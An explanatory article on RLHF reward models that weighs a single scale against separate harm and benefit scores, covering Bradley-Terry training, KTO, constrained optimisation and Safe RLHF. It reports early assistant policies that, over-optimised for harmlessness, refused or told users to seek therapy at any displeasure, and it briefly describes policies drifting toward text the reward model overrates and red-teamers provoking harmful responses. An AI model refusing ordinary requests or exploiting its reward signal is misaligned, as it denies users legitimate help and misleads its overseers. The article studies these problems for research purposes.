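# Should Learned Reward Models Put Harms and Benefits on Separate Scales?

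## What a reward model is and what separate scales would mean

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system, usually with a single number, after training on human judgments about which outputs are better. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can often tell a good answer to an open-ended question from a bad one, but they cannot read millions of answers, and no formula can make the judgment for them. The reward model therefore scores the answers in their place.

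Scoring a response with a single number causes problems because people often weigh a bad outcome more heavily than a good one of the same size, and they can see the same thing as both good and bad. For example, a response may give a user exactly the help they wanted and also put someone in danger. Researchers disagree about whether a reward model should combine harm and benefit into one score or keep them on separate scales.

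### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models are trained on comparisons. A judge, typically a paid crowdworker and sometimes another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks one. That choice is recorded as a preference label. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that such labels often combine several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which developers write into guidelines and crowdworkers then interpret.

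A preference label records which response won, but not by how much. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Labels are also noisy, and in the same project the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a judge who favours a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

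To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means it wins about 95% of the time. People's choices sometimes form patterns that no set of scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the example of cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different qualities decide the different comparisons.

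The network itself is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. For each labelled pair it scores both responses, and the training procedure computes a loss, where $y_w$ is the response the judge chose and $y_l$ the one they passed over:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

If the network scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the whole dataset. Nobody ever supplies a target score for an individual response.

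The second half of the procedure trains the policy. The policy is the language model that will talk to users, treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Human judges have no part in this loop. Bai and colleagues ran this loop on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model wrote.

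Left alone, the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

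where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. How much it matters varies. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

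### The missing zero point

Suppose somebody adds 100 to the score of every response to one prompt. The two hundreds cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\big(r(x, y_1) + 100\big) - \big(r(x, y_2) + 100\big) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

The predicted choices stay the same, the loss stays the same, and no quantity of further comparisons will reveal the change. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove this and add a companion result: the shift does not alter the best policy either. With the KL penalty in place, that policy gives each response the probability

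$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top of the fraction and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels.

So comparisons don't set a zero point, a score that separates good from bad or safe from harmful. Suppose a prompt asks for a poison recipe and two responses both supply a working one, but only the first includes a warning. A judge picks the first. The resulting label has the same form as a label for the better of two sonnets, and it doesn't record that either recipe is harmful. Scores of 1 and −1 fit this label, and so do 101 and 99.

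Developers often set a zero by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention the common practice of shifting scores so that they average zero for each prompt. A score of zero then marks a typical response to that prompt, whether that is a decent sonnet or a recipe for poison.

This point concerns only what the labels determine, and a trained network can behave better than they require. One network scores every prompt, so what it learns on some prompts carries over to others. When Bai and colleagues ran their model on an outside collection of conversations in which each AI response was tagged as harmful or not harmful, the harmful ones scored significantly lower. That is encouraging, but a lower average doesn't establish which score separates harmful responses from the rest, and they call the scores "not directly meaningful" on their own.

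A zero point has to come from a different kind of question. Judges could rate one response at a time, though Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and treats ratings as secondary. Judges could also say whether a response is safe, as they did in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023).

### Where the helpful and harmless split came from

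Asking about harm and benefit separately owes much to a 2022 project by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They ran two versions of the same task. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. For the assistant, the researchers then pooled the two sets and trained one reward model with one score.

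They also trained reward models on each kind of comparison alone. Each model did far worse than chance on the kind it had not seen, which means that it systematically preferred the wrong response rather than just guessing. When a user wants to rob a bank, for example, the more helpful plan is also the more harmful one. Some of this opposition comes from how the researchers gathered the data, since red-teamers write prompts on which helping does harm. The aims hardly conflict on a request for a packing list. Bai and colleagues write that harmlessness often "acts as a constraint on helpfulness", which is a narrower claim than that the two are opposites.

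The tension also appeared in the policies, early versions of which told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed over-optimisation for harmlessness. A flat "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, while no equally simple reply scores well on helpfulness. They had also made the problem worse by instructing crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, so the data showed models what to avoid but hardly ever what a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request looks like.

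A footnote in the same paper comes close to the present dispute. The researchers remarked that there was no good reason to use the reward model's score directly as the reward. They guessed that it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more strongly to improve the worst outputs, but did not try it.

### Three things "separate" can mean

People who argue for separate scales may have any of three decisions in mind.

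With *separate questions*, the developer asks judges which response is more helpful and, in a different task, which is more harmful, rather than asking which is better overall.

*Separate scores* concern what the network learns. A developer can train two networks, one that scores benefit and another, called a cost model, that scores only how harmful a response is. Or a developer can train a multi-head reward model, a single network with several outputs that each score a different quality.

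*Separate roles* means that harm and benefit are treated differently when the policy is trained. Training might set a limit on harm that no amount of benefit can offset, or it might give harm twice the weight of benefit.

A developer can ask separate questions about harm and benefit, learn separate scores for them, or give them different roles, without doing all three. Bai and colleagues asked separate questions and then learned a single score. Another developer might learn two scores and subtract harm from benefit, so that a point of each counts equally. Roles can differ with no learned harm score at all, for instance when a fixed list of banned content blocks some outputs and an ordinary reward model ranks the rest. Learning separate scores without separate questions is harder. An overall verdict constrains only the combined score, which can be split into harm and benefit in many ways,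 so the developer needs some other source for the split, such as an existing classifier for toxic text. Dai and colleagues did all three together, then ran experiments to examine the parts, including a comparison with a fixed balance between the two scores.

### A worked example

A user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Response A gives thorough instructions, including a mixture of household chemicals that can release toxic gas. Response B only suggests a plunger. Suppose A has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 5, and B has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 0.

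| | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm | With a harm weight of 2 | With a harm limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 8 | 5 | 3 | −2 | over the limit |
| Response B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | within the limit |

Plain subtraction gives a tie. A developer can break it by choosing a harm weight, μ, the number of units of benefit that one unit of harm cancels. With μ = 2, A comes to 8 − 2 × 5 = −2 while B stays at 3. Any weight above 1 favours B, and any weight below 1 favours A. Weighted subtraction is one form of scalarisation, which means turning several scores into one number. A harm limit instead excludes any response whose harm exceeds a set level, whatever its benefit, so a limit of 4 rules A out.

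Both devices select B here, but they would give different results if A were more useful. If A's benefit rose to 14, it would score 4 with a harm weight of 2 and beat B. The limit would still exclude A, even if its benefit were 80.

A harm limit also needs data that fix a zero point for the harm scores, while a harm weight doesn't when the choice is between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the harm scores come from comparisons alone, which don't fix a zero point, and training happens to place them 10 points higher, at 15 for A and 10 for B. With a harm weight of 2, the totals become −22 and −17, so B still leads by 5. But the limit of 4 now rejects both responses, including the plunger.

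### The human side, and three positions

Three terms from psychology recur in the debate. Loss aversion means weighting a loss λ times as much as an equal gain, where λ is greater than 1. Negativity bias is the broader claim that bad things affect people more than equally good ones do. Ambivalence means evaluating the same thing both strongly positively and strongly negatively at once.

λ describes how people weigh losses, and μ is a setting that a developer chooses. Somebody who wanted a model to copy human loss aversion might set μ equal to λ, but would need to justify that choice. Ambivalence is a separate problem that no choice of weight addresses. A judge could well feel torn about response A and mildly pleased with response B, yet plain subtraction gives both responses a 3.

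There are three main positions on the design. The first is to keep a single scale, on the ground that judges have already weighed harm against benefit when they choose, so their labels reflect that weighting. The second is to score harm separately and limit it, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for exceeding the limit. The third is to score harm and benefit separately but trade them off by an explicit rule, such as a harm weight, which developers can inspect and change without collecting new labels.

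## The case for one scale

The argument for a single scale predates chat assistants and comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number after each action and learns to make the long-run total as large as possible. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be described as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. If Sutton is right, one number can represent both the goal of helping people and the goal of not hurting them.

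Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind later went further in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), conjecturing that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities. They distinguish this conjecture from the reward hypothesis, and the dispute about harm and benefit doesn't depend on it. But they also remark in passing that a scalar reward can capture a weighted mix of objectives, different balances between sooner and later, and an appetite for risk or a dislike of it. On this view, a developer who cares about both helpfulness and safety can weight them and add them up, and one who especially dreads bad outcomes can adjust the scale so that those outcomes count for more. A person can also supply the number, roughly as a crowdworker does when choosing between two answers, and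 Silver and colleagues think this suits fuzzy goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind.

On this view, a reward model can still keep track of many things internally. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, sketch a neural network that takes in an agent's interactions with its user and environment and "outputs a scalar reward". For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. Even *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which criticizes the reward hypothesis, accepts that having several drives doesn't refute it, because a fixed function can combine them into one number and can take the context as an input if their weights depend on it. Reward models already do this, since the prompt is part of their input.

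### What the axioms guarantee

The mathematics behind Sutton's informal statement dates from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a single number can represent someone's preferences among risky options if those preferences meet four conditions, or axioms.

Suppose a developer compares three answers to the question about the blocked drain: thorough and safe instructions, a suggestion to use a plunger, and instructions for a mixture that can release toxic gas. *Completeness* means that, for any two answers, the developer either prefers one or judges them equally good, which is different from having no view. *Transitivity* means that if the developer ranks the safe instructions above the plunger and the plunger above the toxic mixture, the safe instructions also rank above the toxic mixture. *Independence* means that if the developer prefers the plunger to the toxic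 mixture, they also prefer a coin flip between the plunger and some third answer to the same coin flip between the toxic mixture and that third answer, however the coin is weighted. *Continuity* means that some gamble between the best and worst answers is exactly as good as the middle one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some rule, called a utility function, gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the option with the higher average utility. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not.

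The drain example shows that one scale can represent how much a harm matters relative to a benefit, without a separate measure of harm. The toxic answer is assigned a utility of 0 and the safe, thorough answer a utility of 1. If the developer finds an assistant that always suggests the plunger exactly as good as one that gives the safe answer 90% of the time and the toxic one 10% of the time, the plunger has a utility of 0.9. Going from the plunger to the safe instructions gains 0.1, and going from the plunger to toxic gas loses 0.9, so this developer counts the harm as nine times as important as the extra help. Such numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent, as Abel and Ho (2026) put it in *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

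This method does not carry over directly to reward models, because the factor of nine came from a question about a gamble and preference labels contain no gambles. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a gap from how reliably judges pick one response over another. If they almost always reject toxic gas in favour of a plunger, and almost always reject a misspelt answer in favour of a correct one, the model will estimate the two gaps as about equal. The theorem guarantees that a suitable scale exists for anyone who meets the axioms, but not that comparisons will recover it.

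### Adding rewards over time

Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with finished outcomes, whereas Sutton's hypothesis is about rewards that accumulate step by step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions needed to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's work to such rewards.

The four axioms nearly suffice. One can define the reward for each event as the change in utility that it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before, so computing it could require a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues wanted a reward that depends only on the latest event, and for this they added a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures and put the same event in front of both. The axiom requires that the gap between them shrink by a factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, which may depend on the event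 but not on the futures. Utility then takes the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is the event, $h$ is what follows it, and $r(t)$ is the event's reward. If two futures have utilities of 10 and 4, and an event with a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9 precedes both, the totals are 10 and 4.6. The gap has gone from 6 to 5.4, and the order is the same.

They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a reward and a discount of this form exist, and they released a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The result strongly supports a single scale, but only for aims that satisfy the axioms, and some aims, including hard limits on harm, do not. Abel helped to prove the theorem but is hardly a partisan of the reward hypothesis, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count as one of the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.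 The fifth axiom matters little for an assistant that gives one answer to one prompt, because the reward model reads the whole exchange anyway, but it matters more for agents that act over many steps.

Bowling and colleagues also address the objection that people aren't rational in this sense, as decades of experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. They reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of somebody pursuing it. That seems right for a designer specifying what a system is for. It is less reassuring for a reward model, which learns from people's actual choices, including the inconsistent ones.

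The KL penalty raises a more technical worry. A policy trained with it spreads its probability over many responses, but under independence a random mixture of two options is never better than the better of the two. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem for the entropy bonus, a closely related term that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. It proposes applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising. Policies trained with the bonus then fit expected utility.

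### Loss aversion fits on one scale

People's heavier weighting of losses can look like evidence for a second scale. It isn't, or not by itself. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, a single function turns each outcome $z$ into a felt value. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the function, which depends on how far the outcome lies from a reference point $z_0$. With $d = z - z_0$ for that distance, it is

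$$v(d) = \begin{cases} d^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (d \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (d < 0). \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ divides gains from losses, and α makes each extra unit matter less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman tested people on money gambles in 1992 and found median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. The function is a single curve with a kink at the reference point, and it is steeper for losses.

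Consider a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 6. Its expected value is 5 − 3 = +2, so somebody who cared only about the average would take it. Now set λ to 1.955, an average from pooled studies of loss aversion, and leave out the curvature by setting α to 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1.955 \times 6) = 5 - 5.865 = -0.865.$$

Turning the bet down has a value of 0, so this person refuses. Any λ above about 1.67 leads to the same refusal, and Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates give the bet a value of about −1.65. The calculation did not require a separate account for losses. As long as the reference point stays fixed, averaging a kinked function is ordinary expected utility, and all four axioms hold.

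However, the kink has to be at a zero point, and comparisons don't fix one. Adding a large enough constant to every score makes every response a gain, so the steeper slope for losses never applies. This shift changes no predicted choice, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it changes the values implied for the person if the reference point stays fixed. A loss-averse scale can therefore be a single scale, but developers can't build one from comparisons alone.

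### KTO, a loss-averse way to train

Ethayarajh and colleagues put a function of this shape directly into the training of language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), dispenses with the separate reward model and with pairs. It needs single responses, each with a label of desirable or undesirable, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The implied reward of a response is how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does:

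$$r_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The value of the response is then

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x, y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x, y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v(x, y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. The S-shaped σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power curve, which made training numerically unstable, and β controls how quickly it flattens out. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which the researchers estimate cheaply by matching prompts with responses to other prompts.

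Suppose $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ equals 1, so the response's reward under the policy is already above the reference point $z_0$. The loss is $0.27\lambda_D$ if the response is labelled desirable and $0.73\lambda_U$ if it is labelled undesirable, in which case training lowers the response's probability.

On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a policy directly from comparisons. More recently, *MR-Align* (2025) draws on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. KTO is a working example for those who hold that one scale can accommodate an asymmetry between good and bad.

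The weighting that worked best differed from human loss aversion, though. Both weights are 1 by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally advise giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. In one experiment they halved $\lambda_D$, so that undesirable examples counted twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to human loss aversion. The model's score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and from 53.5 to 47.0 on school mathematics problems. Both are tests of ability, on which a dreadful answer loses no more marks than a mediocre one. The researchers suggest that giving undesirable examples more weight may work better where avoiding the worst outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

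KTO also doesn't address harm and benefit within one response, because it applies its two weights according to the label of the whole response. Response A to the drain question, with a benefit of 8 and a harm of 5, gets a single label. If that label is "desirable", training makes the toxic mixture more likely along with the good advice. A loss-averse judge who weighted the harm separately would score the response 8 − 1.955 × 5 = −1.775, but one who first subtracted the harm from the benefit would see only a gain of 3, so loss aversion wouldn't apply. Much of the training data adds to the problem. To reuse existing comparisons, the researchers labeled each winner desirable and each loser undesirable, an assumption they call naive, and under that rule the poison recipe with the warning counts as desirable.

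### Somebody has to set the exchange rate

The most practical argument for one scale is that an assistant can send only one response. Training, too, can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely. A developer who has separate benefit and harm scores for both answers to the drain question still doesn't know which to send. The developer needs a rule for how much harm a given benefit is worth, so keeping two scores only postpones that decision. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), written to rebut Silver and colleagues, also describes an agent with several objectives as maximising some measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs.

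If somebody must set the rate at which harms trade against benefits, a judge who can see the actual responses may well be the best person to do it. A fixed harm weight applies the same rate to a blocked drain and to a medical emergency, where a risky instruction might be the right one. The judge can treat the two cases differently without having to explain how.

But once a judge has merged harm and benefit into one score, a developer can't change how much each counts. Responses A and B tied at 3 under plain subtraction, and a developer who later decides to count harm double can't tell from that score which of them should fall. Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about agents. An agent that has seen only a combined reward has no basis for adapting when priorities change, while one that has learned about each component can adjust almost at once. They also dispute Silver and colleagues'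 description of the single reward as the general case and multiple objectives as a special one. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles several rewards also handles one, but not the reverse.

Supporters of a single scale can answer that developers can change the balance between harm and benefit by retraining the model. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, users' feedback keeps adjusting how the network combines its signals into a reward. This can work for the fitness assistant because the network receives heart rate, sleep and step counts as separate measurements. A preference label doesn't measure harm and benefit separately, so a developer who wants a different balance has to collect new labels or find another source for the separate measurements.

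## The case for a separate harm score with a limit

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, a field that grew up around robots and other machines that can injure people, often set a ceiling on harm and train the system to be as useful as possible below it. They do this instead of setting an exchange rate between harm and benefit, which supporters of a single scale say a developer with separate scores must still do. Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models as Safe RLHF, writing in their conference slides that "being safe is a constraint."

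### Why set a limit

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), took the idea from engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. They argue that a penalty is a poor way to express this requirement. The designer has to weigh the penalty against the task reward, and no calculation before training shows which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that loses 100 points for a collision but may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere, or if its estimates of future reward are poor.

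Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about neural networks in general. In one example, the goal is a network in which at least half the parameters are zero. Finding a penalty weight that achieved this took seven full training runs, whereas a method that works with the limit directly needs one. They also argue that limits improve accountability, because anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses may then produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anybody having approved that trade.

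Ramirez and colleagues confine their argument to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that penalties may suit a quantity that is one consideration among several. Much of the disagreement about chat assistants is over which of these two groups a given harm belongs to. A limit is plausible for instructions for making toxic gas, but not for a slightly tactless remark.

Developers who set a limit must also define harm. *ROSARL* (2023) objects that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, so developers should put the effort into one better reward. Ray and colleagues concede that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent, but they answer that developers can learn costs from human judgments, as they do rewards. They also conjecture that learned costs will carry over to new tasks better than learned rewards. A reward for assembling one product may be useless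 for another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical form of a harm limit is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state and takes an action, which earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ for its average total of cost $i$, and $b_i$ for the limit on that cost. The task is then

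$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

*ActSafe* (2024) uses the example of a robot whose reward rises as it nears its destination and whose harm score rises by 1 with each collision. If the harm score is limited to 0.01 per trip, the robot may collide once in a hundred trips on average, and arriving sooner doesn't allow it any more collisions. The same setup can apply to a chat assistant, where the prompt is the state and the response can be treated as a single action.

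Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call constraints a prevalent approach to safety but find that they are written in many different ways. A limit on average cost is one of them. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, and on the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. They say that cost functions can express a wide range of limits, and regard this as a corollary of Sutton's reward hypothesis. Someone who favours limits can therefore agree that numbers represent goals well and object only to using a single number.

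### Separate questions and a safety label

Safe RLHF learns both the reward and the cost from people. Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidates and recruited 70 annotators through a data company. The annotators first labelled each exchange, consisting of a prompt and a single response, as safe or unsafe. An exchange was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, financial crime, privacy violations and self-harm. Because the label covers the whole exchange, a polite refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe.

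The annotators then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Annotators label the plan "unsafe" and the refusal "safe". The researchers learned early on that annotators could find the separation between helpfulness and harmlessness artificial and hard to grasp, so they wrote two guides with examples.

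The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model.

### A learned zero point

Harm rankings alone would leave the cost model without a zero point, and a limit needs one. In the first round of data, annotators labelled both responses unsafe in 13,687 pairs, both safe in 12,811, and one of each in only 4,837. A ranking has the same form in all three cases. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the loss. Let $y_a$ be the response that the annotator ranked as more harmful and $y_b$ the other one, and let $s(y)$ be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The cost model $C$ then minimises the average of

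$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x, y_a) - C(x, y_b)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s(y_a)\, C(x, y_a)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s(y_b)\, C(x, y_b)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to harm. The other two push the harm score of an unsafe response above zero and the score of a safe response below zero.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too. For each prompt, imagine a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fix its cost at 0. An annotator who labels $y$ unsafe has in effect ranked it as more harmful than $y_0$, and the Bradley-Terry model gives that ranking a probability of

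$$\sigma\big(C(x, y) - C(x, y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x, y)\big).$$

For a response labelled safe, the ranking is reversed and the probability is $\sigma(-C(x, y))$. Nobody has to write the imagined response, because the formula uses only its cost.

Adding a constant to every cost now changes the loss, because the cost of $y_0$ stays at 0. The two poison recipes from earlier are both unsafe, and the one without a warning is more harmful. If the recipe with the warning has a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 1, the loss is about 1.75, because the negative cost marks a working poison recipe as safe. Costs of 2 and 4 have the same gap, but the loss is only about 0.27.

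The safety labels made a large difference. A model trained only on the first round's harm rankings predicted the annotators' rankings 69.5% of the time but their safety labels only 55.4% of the time, close to guessing. Its scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them. With the labels, the cost model predicted 74.47% of rankings and 95.62% of safety labels. Its accuracy on safety labels fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, after the researchers had added prompts from their own attacks on the language model.

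However, the zero point is only as good as the definition of harm used to set it. One of the 14 harm categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so a developer who wanted an assistant to discuss politics freely would have to collect new labels.

### From a strict limit to an average

Dai and colleagues start with a strict limit. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while $C(x, y) \le 0$ holds for every prompt and every response it might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, since a language model gives some probability to almost any response. They therefore limit the average cost instead:

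$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x, y)\big] + d \le 0.$$

The constant $d$ is a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the second and third, so in those two rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

The change weakens the limit considerably. In the blocked drain example, response A was more useful than response B, but its harm of 5 exceeded the limit of 4, while B had a harm of 0. Subtracting 4 from each harm score puts the limit at zero and gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −4. Under an average limit with no margin, a policy that maximizes benefit will give A 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. With a margin of 3, it can still give A 20% of the time.

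Under an average limit, very safe responses can offset harmful ones, so the policy can produce some harmful responses and still meet the limit. The average also runs across prompts, so a harmless poem can help offset a recipe for toxic gas. Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed penalties for allowing a few unsafe responses in exchange for helpfulness, but an average limit allows that too. Later methods are designed to tighten the limit.

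### How the harm weight moves

To train a policy under this limit, Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. It moves the limit into the objective and multiplies it by a harm weight μ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \mu\, J_C(\pi).$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase this quantity and μ to decrease it. If the policy exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and raising μ lowers the quantity without bound, so no gain in benefit can make up for exceeding the limit. If the policy is safely within the limit, $J_C$ is negative and μ falls towards 0, so training optimizes the policy mainly for benefit.

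At any given moment, then, the policy is trained on a weighted subtraction of harm from benefit. The developer chooses the limit, and training searches for the weight. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which μ never moves from its starting value. (Whether some fixed weight could always do the same job is a separate mathematical question.)

In practice the two updates alternate. The training procedure first adjusts the policy to raise $(r - \mu C)/(1 + \mu)$, where the division keeps a large μ from causing oversized steps. Then it updates the multiplier:

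$$\ln \mu_{k+1} = \ln \mu_k + \alpha\, \mu_k\, J_C(\pi_k),$$

where α is a step size and $k$ counts the updates. Using the logarithm keeps μ positive, and a moving average of recent costs supplies the estimate of $J_C$.

The third round of training began with μ = 1, α = 0.04 and a margin of 3. Suppose the average cost is then −1. The typical response is safe, but by less than the margin, so $J_C$ = −1 + 3 = 2. The update gives ln μ = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so μ rises to about 1.083 and harm counts for slightly more in the next policy update. If the average cost later falls to −5, $J_C$ becomes −2 and the next update lowers μ to about 0.993.

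### What happened to Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that is far weaker than today's assistants. In each of three rounds, annotators labelled responses from the current model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models and then a new policy. From the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful responses themselves, and added the kinds of prompts that had worked to the prompt set. Annotation cost about $70,000.

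On the evaluation prompts, annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The model also became more helpful. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, its Elo rating, a measure also used to rank chess players, rose by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, gains of that size mean people would prefer the final model to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

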